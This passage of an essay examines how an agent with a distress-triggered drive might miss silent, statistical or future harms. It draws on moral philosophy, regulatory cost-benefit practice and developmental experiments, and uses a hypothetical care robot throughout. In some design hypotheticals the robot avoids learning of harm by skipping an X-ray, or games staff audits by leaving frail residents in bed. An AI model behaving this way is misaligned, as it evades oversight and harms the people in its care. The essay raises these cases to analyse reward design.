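The three accounts imply different estimates of *E*(*s*). It is the distress the agent thinks the victim feels on Nichols's account, the distress people usually feel after such an event on Hume's, and what the agent would feel in the victim's place on Smith's. Suppose the nursing home robot helps in an operating theatre and is about to cut a nerve that an anaesthetised patient needs to use a hand. Finishing the job is worth 3, *w* is 2, and people who lose the use of a hand usually suffer at a level of 5. Carrying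 on is worth 3 − (2 × 0) = 3 with Nichols's estimate, unless the robot also considers how the patient will feel on waking. It is worth 3 − (2 × 5) = −7 with Hume's, so the robot stops.

The table shows whether each input would give the drive something to respond to, assuming that the agent knows the relevant facts.

| Victim | Distress cue | Distress the victim feels now (Nichols) | Distress such events usually cause (Hume) | What the agent would feel in the victim's place (Smith) |
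|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent man with a wrenched shoulder | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anaesthetised patient with a cut nerve | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cheerful man who has lost his reason | No | No | Unclear, since others like him may be cheerful too | Yes |
| Child who has lost a few IQ points to lead | No | No | No | Only if the agent would mind the loss |
| Two expected deaths in a city of a million | No | No | Only if the agent pictures a victim | Only if the agent pictures a victim |

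Hume's estimate covers more cases than a distress cue does, but it still depends on cues indirectly. People know how much sorrow a misfortune usually brings because earlier victims showed it or talked about it. If nobody with a certain injury ever complained, no general rule about it would form. The rule can survive one man who suffers silently, but a robot that worked only with such men might gradually unlearn it through extinction. Smith's estimate avoids this problem because the agent consults its own reactions instead of other people's, but those reactions then have to be a good guide to the victim's.

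### Where the estimate goes wrong

An estimate based on the situation is only as good as the agent's understanding of it. The driver in 1968 was unaware of the harm, and the surgeons who operated on newborns probably misunderstood it. Smith made a similar mistake when he wrote that an infant feels only the present moment's uneasiness, "which can never be great". The stress responses that Anand and Hickey describe make that hard to believe, and the mother in his example may have judged better than he did.

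A drive of this sort also gives the agent a reason not to find out whether someone has been harmed. An agent that wants to avoid signs of distress can leave the room, and one that wants to avoid unpleasant beliefs can skip an X-ray that might reveal an injury.

An agent that imagines itself in a victim's place also projects its own tastes onto the victim. Nichols retells Hoffman's example of a 13-month-old who offered a sad-looking adult the child's own beloved doll. Hoffman took such behaviour as a sign that young children confuse other people's feelings with their own. Nichols replies that the child gave the doll to the adult, and so seems to have known who was sad, but was bad at guessing what would help. The philosopher Lawrence Blum argues that understanding others means recognising that they may not feel as you would in their situation, but that takes knowledge of the particular person.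 A robot that never gets cold would learn nothing about a man without a blanket by imagining itself in his bed.

Projection can also produce concern where none may be warranted. Smith calls the pity people feel for the dead an "illusion of the imagination". The cheerful man's case is harder to judge. The onlooker is right to pity him if he has lost something that matters whether or not he misses it. But if only his feelings count, the pity is misplaced, and a robot that shared it might keep interrupting his singing to treat a misery he doesn't have. Imagining oneself in his place can't settle this, because the onlooker has to imagine losing his own reason while keeping enough of it to be horrified, and Smith concedes that this may be impossible.

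The method is hardest to apply when there is no particular person to imagine. In Parfit's nuclear waste case, someone can picture a woman dying of radiation at 40. But the alternative is that she never exists, which is no easier to picture than being dead.

The factory owner could imagine one of the million residents, but the smoke has only a 1 in 500,000 chance of killing her. If her death would give a reading of 10, that risk gives 10/500,000, or 0.00002, which is far too little to feel. If he pictures her dead instead, he gets the full 10, but he would get the same 10 whether the smoke was going to kill two people or 2,000. To reach the right total of 20, or two deaths at 10 each, he has to multiply 0.00002 by the million residents, which he can't do by imagining how anybody feels.

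## The view that such harms call for counting and rules, not feeling

A public health department can estimate the harm from the factory's smoke by multiplying the extra risk to each person by the number of people who breathe it. The factory owner can't do this multiplication in his imagination, but the department can do it without anyone picturing a dying resident. Some writers conclude that sympathy is the wrong tool for statistical, distant and future harms, however far learning or imagination can extend it.

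### Bloom's spotlight

In his 2016 book *Against Empathy*, the psychologist Paul Bloom argues for relying on counting and rules rather than empathy, by which he means feeling what another person feels. Carnegie Council's *Against Empathy* (2016) records a talk in which he compares empathy to a spotlight. It makes people kinder to whoever they focus on, but they often focus on the wrong person, and it doesn't show them how many others they are overlooking.

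One of Bloom's examples is a vaccination programme in New York. The vaccine makes a little girl extremely ill, and she dies. Bloom thinks the city would most likely shut the programme down, even if it was saving many other children. Anyone can feel for the girl and her family. But the children the vaccine saved look like any other healthy children, and their parents don't know that they would have died without it.

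Suppose the disease would kill 20 children a year without the vaccine, and the vaccine kills one. Closing the programme then costs 19 lives a year. A drive triggered by distress would favour closing it, because the girl's family are grieving while the 20 children are out playing. Once the disease returned, 20 families would grieve, and an agent that linked their grief to the closure could learn that closing was a mistake. But the children would already be dead. (In real life, Bloom thinks empathy is only one cause of vaccine refusal, which has also become a way of showing political loyalty.)

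Some decisions don't produce even a late signal. When Michael Dukakis was governor of Massachusetts, a prisoner named Willie Horton assaulted one person and raped another while on temporary release, and the state ended the release programme. Bloom says analyses at the time suggested that the programme had been reducing assaults, rapes and murders. If so, ending it harmed people, but each would look like the victim of an ordinary crime.

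Bloom also cites an experiment by Batson in which people could move a dying girl up a waiting list for treatment, ahead of children with a stronger claim. According to the World Economic Forum's *Baby seals, vaccine refuseniks and the trouble with empathy* (2016), three-quarters of those told to imagine her feelings wanted to move her up, compared with a third of those told to be objective. The nursing home robot did much the same when it gave the absent woman's painkiller to the crying resident. But the robot had only a cry to respond to, whereas these people could have imagined the other children too. A drive based on imagination can therefore fail in the same way as one triggered by cues if the agent imagines only one of the people affected.

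### Wrongs with no victim in mind

The philosopher Jesse Prinz goes further in a paper also called *Against Empathy* (2011). He argues that people don't need empathy to judge that something is wrong, and gives cases in which there is no suffering to share or nobody thinks of it. A pickpocket's victim may not have noticed the theft. A sniper's victim may have died before he could feel anything. The victims of fraud and tax evasion are usually too indirect to come to mind. An unfair tax may be wrong because it ignores what people deserve, whether or not it makes anybody miserable.

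Prinz thinks people often react to the type of act, so that once they classify something as stealing or torture, they feel angry without having to think about the victim. On Blair's account, a child acquires such reactions from seeing the victim cry. Prinz thinks punishment can instill them instead. A child who hits a playmate may lose a privilege, fear losing her parents' love and copy their outrage, and by then she may no longer be thinking about the playmate.

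This would help the silent man in the nursing home. If staff who knew about his injury reprimanded the robot, it could learn to avoid wrenching his shoulder even though he never cried out. His silence wouldn't extinguish what the robot had learned either, as long as the reprimands continued. But staff can only reprimand the robot for injuries they know about.

Training by reprimand can also teach the wrong things. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, point out that children can learn to feel outrage at people who work on Sundays, or at consensual sex between men. They argue that to explain why these acts aren't morally wrong, we have to ask whether they harm anyone or leave anyone unjustly worse off. People in 1968 could make the opposite mistake and overlook a harmful act, because they had learned to condemn named types of act, such as stealing and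 torture, and filling a car with petrol didn't belong to any of them.

Prinz relies partly on anger at types of acts, but he suggests that measuring the amount of harm would often be a better guide to blame than empathy. He also sees some value in concern, which need not match what the other person feels. If an addict is euphoric after taking another dose, someone who shares her feelings may be pleased, but someone concerned about her will worry. So concern can arise when the addict isn't distressed, though the concerned person still has to know that the drug is doing damage.

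### Whether distance changes what people owe

The philosopher Peter Singer asks what people ought to do, whatever they feel. He wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) while at least nine million refugees from East Bengal were short of food and shelter. Britain had given £14.75 million, which Singer compares with the more than £275 million it had already committed to its share of the development costs of Concorde, a supersonic airliner.

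Singer's principle is that if people can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it. Someone who passes a shallow pond where a child is drowning should therefore wade in, even though it will ruin his clothes. The principle has no exception for distance, so it applies equally to helping a stranger ten thousand miles away. It also applies when others could help, since a row of idle onlookers wouldn't excuse the passerby for leaving the child to drown.

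Singer accepts that people are more likely to help someone nearby and that they feel less guilty when others do nothing, but he replies that this explains their behavior without justifying it. Distance could still matter indirectly if it made it harder to know what would help, although he thought relief workers had largely solved that problem. In *Outsiders* (2004), he wrote that he knew of nobody who had disputed his claim about distance in itself. However, the philosopher Frances Kamm has argued that being near someone can strengthen a duty to rescue them.

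The refugees' suffering was visible, so a film crew could have shown it to people in Britain. But Singer's principle covers anything bad that someone can prevent, and two expected deaths from a factory's smoke are bad even if nobody learns who died.

Bloom's main claim is that empathy often moves people to help the wrong person. Prinz thinks people can judge that something is wrong without empathy. Singer denies that distance justifies doing less. Someone could agree with Singer that the refugees' suffering mattered just as much as a neighbour's and still think that few people would send money unless they felt something.

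### How regulators turn deaths into dollars

Government agencies have counted harms of this kind for decades. In 2024, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tightened its limit on fine particles, which come from sources such as power stations and can cause heart attacks and early death. Roughly, it put a value on cleaner air in four steps.

1. Link exposure to harm. Epidemiologists compare groups with different exposures, as Needleman did with lead. KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) mentions Harvard's Six Cities study, which ran from the 1970s to the 1990s and found higher risks in more polluted places.
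2. Estimate how many people the rule would save. The EPA expected it to prevent up to 4,500 early deaths and 290,000 lost workdays by 2032.
3. Convert the deaths into money. According to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026), the EPA has valued each life at roughly $11.7 million.
4. Compare the benefits with the cost. Human Rights Watch's *US Will Stop Considering Pollution’s Cost to Health* (2026) reports that the EPA expected up to $46 billion in net benefits, and up to $77 in reduced health costs for each dollar spent.

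Multiplying 4,500 deaths by $11.7 million gives about $53 billion. The EPA's full calculation was more complicated but produced a similar figure.

The $11.7 million is a "value of a statistical life", not a price for the right to kill a particular person. Economists estimate such values from what people will pay to reduce a small risk, or from the extra wages they want for dangerous work. Suppose each of the million residents near the factory would pay $23.40 to avoid a 1 in 500,000 risk of death. Together they would pay $23.4 million to prevent two expected deaths, or $11.7 million for each. If a filter costs $10 million, the owner should fit it, even if no one has fallen ill or shown distress.

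The total doesn't show who bears the risk. Two expected deaths come to $23.4 million whether the smoke spreads over the whole state or settles on one street that already has five other factories. Human Rights Watch describes a heavily polluted part of Louisiana known as Cancer Alley, where the people living beside the plants are disproportionately Black. The total also leaves out harms that nobody has studied. If nobody has linked a chemical to a disease in step 1, steps 2 and 3 give zero, even if the chemical makes many people ill.

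Harms far in the future can also count for almost nothing, because economists usually give less weight to later costs and benefits. If an agency discounted them by 3% a year, a death 300 years from now would be valued at about $1,650 instead of $11.7 million. In Parfit's nuclear waste case, the agency could count every person the radiation kills and still choose to bury the waste.

An agency can also stop calculating the number, as the EPA did in January 2026. It stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, but kept estimating what its rules cost industry. Hirji reports in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits* that the agency said its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision". The agency insists that it still considers people's health. Joseph Goffman, who ran its air office under President Biden,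 replied that it could publish a range of estimates, as it had done before. The legal scholar Richard Revesz told KIOS that benefits without a dollar value are easier to ignore when the costs have one.

Goffman's answer is good. An agency that is unsure how many lives a rule will save should publish a wide range, because people can easily treat a blank beside a cost in dollars as zero. Researchers outside the agency can still do the calculation. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates the harm from extra air pollution after the repeal of standards for cars and power plants at about $780 billion. But regulators don't have to act on an outside estimate.

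### Rights, prohibitions and people not yet born

If someone is assaulted under anaesthetic, is not injured and never finds out, the assault adds nothing to a count of deaths, illnesses or lost workdays. A law against assault still protects them, because it forbids the act whether or not they suffer. Prinz similarly thinks that a general idea of human dignity may matter more than shared feelings when people reason about rights.

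Rights also limit what counting can justify. If skipping the filter saved the factory owner $30 million, he would save more than the two expected deaths are valued at, at $11.7 million each. A right to clean air could still forbid it. But rights are hard to apply to small risks, since almost everything people do puts somebody in slight danger. Someone has to decide how much risk violates a right, and that again requires counting.

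Some governments have appointed officials to speak for people who don't exist yet. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who advises public bodies and reviews their decisions but can't veto them. Israel's parliament had a similar commissioner from 2001 to 2006, then let the post lapse. Such an official can ask who will be living beside a waste dump in 2090. But people who haven't been born can't complain about their representative or choose another, as a lawyer's client can.

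### Whether people would act on the numbers

Persson and Savulescu accept that empathy favours people who are nearby, familiar and few in number, but they would rather correct empathy than get rid of it. They define empathy as imagining what someone feels, and point out that people can do this deliberately. If you hear that you will be in severe pain later today, you imagine it at once. You are much less likely to imagine pain a year from now, but you can remind yourself that it will be just as bad and make an effort to picture it. They think people can do the same for strangers and later generations, though never perfectly.

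For a large group, they suggest imagining one member's suffering and then telling yourself that everyone else's is just as real, so your concern should be proportionally greater. This may well help, but the second step is multiplication, which the factory owner couldn't do by imagining.

Persson and Savulescu have a better case on motivation. They allow that Bloom may be right that good policies are best devised without empathy, but they doubt that people would stick to such policies. Almost anyone can see that a smaller pain today is better than a much bigger one next week, yet people find it hard to choose the smaller pain. Kauppinen (2013), in *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*, also argues that empathy can serve moral judgement if people regulate it. Peterson, in *Is My Feeling Your Pain Bad for Others?*, treats empathy as a virtue that people can cultivate rather than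 a fixed trait.

Prinz doubts that empathy motivates people much. He cites evidence that it leads them to help only when helping requires little of them, and thinks guilt and anger are stronger motives. Persson and Savulescu reply that he can't easily call empathy a weak motive while also complaining that it makes people move a patient to the front of a queue.

Bloom agrees that people need some feeling to make them act, but thinks it can be guilt, shame, concern for their reputation or compassion. By compassion he means caring about people without sharing their pain, and he thinks it can extend to millions of people who haven't been born. Persson and Savulescu object that compassion has the same biases as empathy, probably because it comes from empathy. *Against Empathy*, a review of Bloom's book in The American Scholar, criticizes him for describing any action he finds reasonable as compassionate.

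Bloom told critics in Boston Review that it was "almost surely mistaken" to see compassion and empathy as "a package". He says that one-year-olds already show kindness, while empathy in his sense develops later. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes agrees with most of Bloom's practical advice, including that people should be more impartial and do more cost-benefit analysis. He thinks Bloom's main valid point is that someone too eager to relieve one person's suffering may harm another person or make the same person worse off later. But Byrnes thinks that what Bloom calls rational compassion comes largely from Sympathy Reward, and the rest from Approval Reward. If he is right, people who lost their sympathy might still hold the principle that everyone's suffering counts but stop caring whether anyone followed it.

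Feeling also helps people learn what to count. If no children had become visibly ill from eating old paint, researchers might have taken much longer to suspect that lead was harming others too. Until then, regulators would have had no estimate to use and no reason to write a rule.

### What the designer of an artificial agent would have to choose

An artificial agent doesn't need sympathy to care about a total if its designers can reward it for keeping that total down. This weakens Persson and Savulescu's objection, but the designers still have to decide how the total should affect what the agent does.

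They could add a second term to the simple drive:

*r* = −*w* × *D*(*x*) − *v* × *Ĥ*

Here *Ĥ* is the agent's estimate of the total harm its choice will cause or leave unrelieved across everyone affected, and *v* is the weight on that estimate. Suppose the resident's pain is 5, the absent woman's pain that evening will be 8, and the one dose would completely relieve either. With *w* at 2 and *v* at 1, giving the dose to the crying resident scores −8, because the resident stops crying but the woman suffers. Saving it for the woman scores −(2 × 5) − 5 = −15. The robot therefore still gives the woman's painkiller to the resident, even though it estimates that the woman needs it more.

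This is because the resident's pain counts twice, once as a cry and once in the total. The robot saves the dose only if *v* is above about 3.3. This is a numerical version of Bloom's worry about trade-offs, since adding a count doesn't help if the pull of visible suffering outweighs it. The designers could set *w* to zero and let the robot treat a cry only as evidence for its estimate. But if its model of a patient was wrong, it would have no separate reason to stop when he screamed. The second term also has the regulators' problem with unstudied harms, since any harm the agent leaves out of the estimate counts as zero.

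The designers could instead give the robot a rule, such as never giving one patient's medicine to another. That protects the woman whatever the weights are, and the robot doesn't have to estimate anyone's pain. But the rule covers only cases the designers thought of. A robot that didn't care about the woman could obey it and still leave her dose on a trolley all night. Risks are even harder to cover with rules, because a ban on any risk of death would stop the robot from lifting frail patients, while a limit of 1 in 500,000 per person would have allowed the factory to kill two people.

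A third possibility is for staff, rather than the robot, to measure the harm. Each month they could X-ray a random sample of residents, including those who never complain, and retrain or withdraw the robot if it was injuring people. The X-rays could reveal injuries that the robot hadn't predicted, but only after they had happened, and small increases would be hard to detect. In a home with 100 residents, a rise from two fractures a year to three could easily be chance. A robot trained on the results might also learn to leave frail residents in bed, because their bones break more easily, and they could develop bedsores that the X-rays wouldn't show.

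## Whether people respond to harm that no one expresses: the experiments

In *Sympathy Through Affective Perspective Taking and Its Relation to Prosocial Behavior*, Vaish, Carpenter and Tomasello (2009) tested whether toddlers would feel sorry for someone who didn't seem upset. In one scene, in a German laboratory, a toddler watched from a parent's lap as a woman drew a house and an apple tree and said how much she liked her picture. When she put it down, another woman grabbed it, tore it up and threw the pieces in a bin. The woman who had drawn it looked on in silence with a blank face.

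The three views of the gap make different predictions about harm that no one expresses. On the learning view, an act should trouble people when it resembles acts that have made others cry. On the situation view, it should trouble them whenever they understand that it has harmed somebody. The counting view is compatible with both predictions, but it also predicts that people will fail to feel troubled when there are many victims or when nobody knows who they are.

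### Toddlers and a calm victim

Vaish and her colleagues tested 64 children, half of them about 18 months old and half about two years old. Each child watched four incidents between two women, involving a necklace, a belt, a drawing and a clay bird. For half the children, one woman took or destroyed the other woman's things. For the other half, she took or destroyed spare objects instead, for example by tearing up a blank sheet of paper. An independent coder checked 64 of the incidents and rated the other woman's face as neutral in 62 and slightly positive in two.

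Of the 32 children who saw her lose her things, 13 gave her a concerned look, compared with 4 of the 32 who saw the harmless version. The coders counted a look as concerned only if the child turned to the victim with a furrowed or raised brow and sad or worried eyes. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 1% of the time.

A few minutes later, the same woman let go of a helium balloon, which floated up to the ceiling. This time she gasped and looked sad for up to two minutes. Of the children who had seen her harmed, 21 helped or comforted her, for instance by handing over one of their own two balloons, patting her or suggesting a ladder, compared with 12 of the other children. So seeing the silent harm seems to have made children readier to respond to visible sadness later, which is different from helping someone who stays calm. The evidence that they cared about a calm victim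 is mostly their concerned looks, where the groups differ by nine children.

The scenes also contained some emotion. The woman spent 45 seconds enjoying each object before she lost it, and the thief spoke in a mildly aggressive voice. Some children may simply have found the thief alarming. Vaish and colleagues reply that children who looked concerned more often also tended to be more helpful later. That correlation was weak (0.24). Among the children who had seen the harm, it was about the same size (0.26) but not statistically significant.

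No group of children saw the victim cry, so the experiment can't show how much visible distress would have added to their concern. The researchers note that about 40% of the children showed concern, similar to the figure in studies with openly upset victims. But those studies used different incidents, so the comparison is rough.

The results clearly count against the idea that children respond only to a victim's distress cues, but they don't settle whether the learning view or the situation view is right. Toddlers with siblings or in day care have probably seen somebody snatch a toy and its owner cry, and may have learned to expect the tears. Vaish and colleagues accept this, but doubt that any of the children had seen one adult tear up another's drawing, so they think the children must have imagined the victim's feelings to some extent. A defender of the learning view could answer that tearing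 up a drawing is similar enough to snatching a toy for the children to expect the same reaction.

The researchers support the idea that children this young can take another person's perspective by citing an experiment in which two-year-olds seemed to anticipate what someone with a false belief would do. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues have since reported, in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, that several attempts to repeat the experiment failed. This weakens the support for perspective-taking as an explanation of the toddlers' concerned looks, but not the evidence that the looks occurred.

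Vaish and colleagues also checked whether concern faded over the four incidents, since the victim never reacted, and found that it didn't. In each incident, between 16% and 19% of the children's looks at her were concerned. But four trials are too few to rule out extinction. At the learning rate of 0.1 used earlier for the nursing home robot, a response would still have 73% of its strength at the start of the fourth trial. A fall of that size could easily be missed in a study where only 13 children showed any concern.

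Vaish and colleagues also think the children needed to understand the loss. In a pilot, 14-month-olds didn't fully grasp what was going on. The researchers think it implausible that toddlers would sympathise with a man on hearing that he hadn't got the job he wanted. They don't expect children to feel for a victim if the children see no sign of distress and don't understand the situation. Most people who bought leaded petrol were in the same position.

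### Later work with children

Chiarella and Poulin-Dubois (2015), in *Aren't you supposed to be sad?*, also studied how 18-month-olds respond to a blank face. The infants watched someone steal an object from a woman, who then showed no emotion. The researchers wanted to know whether the infants would distrust her as a guide to feelings. According to WGBH's *What babies understand about adult sadness* (2015), the infants didn't. They were just as willing to fetch things she couldn't reach, and they offered her a teddy bear when she acted sad.

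Here too, the infants offered comfort after a visible cue. The experiment's modest but useful result is that infants aren't less sympathetic to a person because she is calm. Unlike the robot with the silent man, these infants apparently didn't take a blank face as proof that nothing was wrong, at least after a short series of events.

Vaish and colleagues took the idea for their study from Jessica Hobson and colleagues, who tore up an adult's drawing in front of older children. The adult again kept a neutral face. Children with autism were less likely than the other children to look at the adult immediately and show concern. But in the hammer experiment that Nichols describes, where a parent pretended to be hurt, autistic children offered comfort as often as other children did.

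These results suggest that people can become concerned in response to either a cue or a situation, and that autism makes it harder to respond to the situation. This favours the situation view. If children only needed to learn that tearing up drawings is bad, the autistic children should have reacted too, since they do learn that hitting is wrong. But autistic children often look less at other people's faces in general, so some may have felt sorry for the woman without looking at her, and the researchers would have missed it.

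Children can also discount a distress cue when the situation doesn't justify it. Jensen and colleagues describe an experiment in which three-year-olds saw an adult become very upset over either a serious harm or a trivial one. The children showed less concern for the adult who was upset over a trivial harm, and were less helpful to her afterwards. An observer's understanding of events can evidently reduce concern as well as increase it. A drive that responded to the cue alone would have treated both adults alike.

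The same review describes a version of the toddler experiment with great apes. A human stole food from one ape while another watched, and the observer later had a chance to help. Apes were no more helpful to a robbed companion than to one who had kept its food. Jensen and colleagues warn against concluding much from this, since the theft may not have seemed serious to the apes, or they may express concern by grooming rather than by helping.

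Concern for a calm person also doesn't reliably lead to action. In *To share or not to share*, Brownell, Svetlova and Nichols (2009) let toddlers choose between delivering food only to themselves and delivering it to another person as well, without giving up any of their own. Jensen and colleagues report that two-year-olds share only after the recipient says explicitly what she wants, and that 18-month-olds hardly share even then. Failing to give somebody food isn't quite the same as harming them, but an agent that waited for a request would overlook the woman in the other wing who needs her painkiller.

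Toddlers may be even less sympathetic outside the laboratory. *The typical and atypical development of empathy* reports that when researchers watched children at nursery, apparent indifference to others was more common than shared distress. In a laboratory, an adult stages an incident right in front of a child who has little else to look at, whereas a child at nursery may be busy with a toy.

No independent team appears to have closely repeated the 2009 experiment with many more children. In their review *Developing kind emotions in caring environments*, Speidel, Orlitsky and colleagues (2026) still report that toddlers are more likely to help someone who has been harmed even when she shows little emotion, but they add no new test. They also note that toddlers help more readily when helping requires little of them.

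### Observers who have never felt pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain, though they grow up seeing others wince and cry. *Is pain the price of empathy?* (Nicolas Danziger and colleagues, 2006) compared how these people and people who feel pain normally judged other people's pain.

When they read or heard about painful situations, the pain-insensitive people gave much the same ratings as everyone else, and they were about as good at recognising pain in a face. But when they watched videos of injuries in which nobody showed or voiced any pain, they gave lower and more variable ratings than the others and found the videos less upsetting.

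This separates reading a cue from imagining a situation. Somebody who has never felt pain can still learn what a grimace means, because grimaces go with injuries and complaints that he can see and hear. In the silent videos, he can see the injury but has no grimace to read and no memory of his own pain. Other people rated these injuries as more painful, presumably because they could recall or imagine how such an injury would feel. Smith described roughly this when he wrote of changing places with the sufferer.

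Hume's account fits these results less well. The pain-insensitive people evidently knew how much suffering an injury usually brings, since their ratings of described injuries were normal. Perhaps a description makes this knowledge easier to use, because it names the injury and the observer can recall what other people have said about it. With a video, the observer has to judge the force of the blow himself.

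The result also counts against Beren Millidge's proposal as a complete explanation of empathy. People who have never felt pain can't have a reward model trained on their own pain, but they still recognise pain in faces. The results from the silent videos fit his proposal better, because these people did worse than others on them.

Among the pain-insensitive people, those who scored higher on emotional empathy tended to rate the pain higher, both for faces and for silent injuries. The other observers showed no such pattern. So some people without pain may make up for the missing experience by paying closer attention to what others feel. However, participants only rated pain, and nobody had to decide whether to stop hurting someone.

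In 2009, Danziger's team scanned the brains of 13 people born unable to feel pain and 13 people who could feel it as they watched videos of injuries and of faces in pain. Jarrett (2009), in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*, reports that the insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex became active in both groups. Researchers had often interpreted activity in these areas as the observer simulating the pain with his own pain circuits. That can't be the whole explanation for people whose bodies never sent pain signals. Danziger's team suggested that the areas respond to how unpleasant an event seems, and noted that they are also active in grief and social rejection.

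However, stronger activity in these areas correlated with stronger bodily arousal only in people who could feel pain. In the pain-insensitive people alone, empathy scores correlated with activity in areas that people use to take someone else's perspective, so they may have been working out what others felt more deliberately. This is encouraging for anyone designing an artificial agent without a body, but brain scans don't measure how well this method works, and the earlier ratings suggest that it works less well when nobody reacts.

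A later experiment suggests a larger role for an observer's own pain. Braboszcz, Brandao-Farinelli and Vuilleumier (2017), in *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, used hypnosis to dull feeling in the right hands of 20 healthy people, three of whom they later excluded because of poor scans. Under hypnosis, heat had to be about 1.3 degrees higher before it hurt. Participants looked at photographs of hands in painful and painless surgical scenes. Without hypnosis, the painful scenes caused more activity than the painless ones in several areas linked with pain, including the insula. During hypnosis, that difference disappeared.

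The photographs showed hands and no faces, so they resemble Danziger's silent videos. The results suggest that people who can feel pain use their own pain system to respond to an injury when nobody is grimacing. But the researchers couldn't collect ratings of pain in the scanner, so the participants may have judged the injuries just as painful while their brains responded less. Researchers still disagree about how pain-insensitive people respond to others' pain. *The Anatomy of Suffering* describes their responses as blunted, whereas Jarrett stresses how much those responses have in common with everyone else's.

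People's concern also depends on what they believe about the victim. Jensen and colleagues describe an experiment in which adults felt much less concern about hands in painful situations if they thought the hands were numb. So adults can adjust their concern to what someone is probably feeling, even when they can't see a face. If the procedure does no lasting damage, they are right to care less. But the same adjustment would reduce their concern for an anaesthetised patient whose surgeon has just cut the wrong nerve. These adults behaved as if using Nichols's estimate (what the victim feels now) rather than Hume's or Smith's.

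### One hungry girl or millions of hungry people

All these victims were individuals whom the observer could see. Researchers have mostly studied statistical victims by asking people for money.

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and Callousness*, paid people $5 to fill in a survey and then invited them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger, and saw her photograph. Others read figures about food shortages affecting millions of people in Africa. In one of the experiments, people donated an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia and $1.14 after reading the figures. Those who saw both donated $1.43, so adding the figures to Rokia's story seems to have reduced donations.

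The researchers also told some participants that people tend to give more to identified victims. These participants then gave less to Rokia but no more to the statistical victims. This is a problem for the counting view as practical advice, because telling people that their feelings were misleading them only made them less generous.

Later work suggests that the effect is much smaller than these donations imply. In 2016, Lee and Feeley combined 41 results on identified and statistical victims and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. With an effect of that size, a random person who read about an identified victim would be more generous than a random person who read about statistical victims about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The effect was larger in some conditions, such as when the appeal showed a photograph of a single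 poor child.

Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) reanalysed the data behind that average and found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies which found an effect were more likely to be published. They also repeated two of the 2007 experiments online with about 1,000 people and found no effect of identifying the victim, or of telling participants about the bias towards identified victims. However, they only asked people what they would donate, whereas the 2007 participants gave away money they had just earned. Settling the question will require a large replication with real money.

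These experiments imperfectly test what a drive triggered by distress would miss, because they varied whether people knew who the victim was, not whether the victim showed distress. Small and Verrochi (2009) ran a closer test. They found that people were more sympathetic and more willing to give when the child in a charity appeal looked sad than when the child looked happy or neutral, though all the children needed help. This suggests that a distress cue strengthens people's response even when they already know the situation, which counts against the strongest form of the situation view, on which a cry is merely evidence.

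The statistical victims in these studies were also already hungry, and a reporter could have photographed any of them. But nobody could identify the two people the factory's smoke is expected to kill, even after their deaths. So even if people turn out to give as much to millions of hungry strangers as to Rokia, that wouldn't show that they would pay for the factory's filter.

### Birds, children and large numbers

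Maier and colleagues suggested that people may be insensitive to the number of victims rather than biased against statistical ones. The best-known evidence for this is a survey from the early 1990s, in which William Desvousges and his colleagues asked Americans how much their households would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil-waste ponds. The average offer was $80 among people told that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, $78 among those told 20,000, and $88 among those told 200,000.

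Households have limited money, so nobody should expect the group told about 200,000 birds to have offered 100 times as much as the group told about 2,000, or $8,000, even if people valued each bird equally. But a tenfold increase from 2,000 to 20,000 birds also seems to have made no difference to the offers. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues suggested that people picture a single exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil and put a price on how the picture makes them feel. The factory owner's picture of one dying resident likewise left out the number of victims.

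This survey is weak evidence. The researchers told people what share of the bird population was at stake, which was much less than 1% for 2,000 birds, less than 1% for 20,000 and about 2% for 200,000. Someone who cared about the survival of the species could reasonably treat all three as minor. Each person also saw only one number, with nothing to compare it to, and nobody had to pay. Exxon funded the research while facing claims for the damage from the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and had an obvious interest in showing that such surveys were unreliable. When the economist Richard Carson reviewed other surveys of this type, he found that in most of them people offered more for larger benefits, though often not in proportion.

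Some researchers report that people feel less and give less as the number of victims grows, an effect they call compassion fade. Västfjäll and colleagues (2014) found that sympathy and donations were highest for a single child, and that the decline could start with the second child. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Butts and colleagues found that larger groups of victims reduced helping on average. People expected to feel less good about helping a large group and thought their help would make less difference.

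This last reason may have little to do with a failure of feeling. A $5 donation might feed one child for a week but leave eight children hungry, so a donor who wants to solve somebody's problem could sensibly prefer the appeal for one child. Many of the experiments also used small samples and hypothetical donations, and journals may have favored results that showed a decline. There is good evidence that feeling seldom grows in proportion to the number of victims, but it is less certain that it often shrinks as the number rises.

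Even feelings that don't grow with the number harmed favour the counting view over the other two. Learning could give somebody an aversion to killing birds, and imagination could make it vivid, but neither would make it ten times stronger for ten times as many birds. But the surveys also show a weakness in some methods of counting, because when regulators ask people what they would pay to prevent a harm, the same insensitivity to numbers can enter the official figures.

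### People who give a kidney to a stranger

Every year a few hundred Americans donate a kidney to someone they have never met. They usually decide without seeing the recipient's face, so their help is hard to explain as a direct response to a distress cue. The neuroscientist Abigail Marsh, one of Blair's co-authors, suspected that donors might still be unusually sensitive to such cues, the opposite of people with psychopathic traits, who tend to respond weakly to fearful faces.

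For *Neural and Cognitive Characteristics of Extraordinary Altruists* (2014), Marsh and her colleagues scanned 19 donors and 20 other people as they looked at faces. On average, the donors' right amygdala was larger and responded more strongly to fearful expressions. People with a stronger response also tended to be better at recognising fear. In later work, Marsh's group asked donors to divide money between themselves and people at various social distances. Most people give up less for a stranger than for a friend, but the donors' generosity declined much less with social distance.

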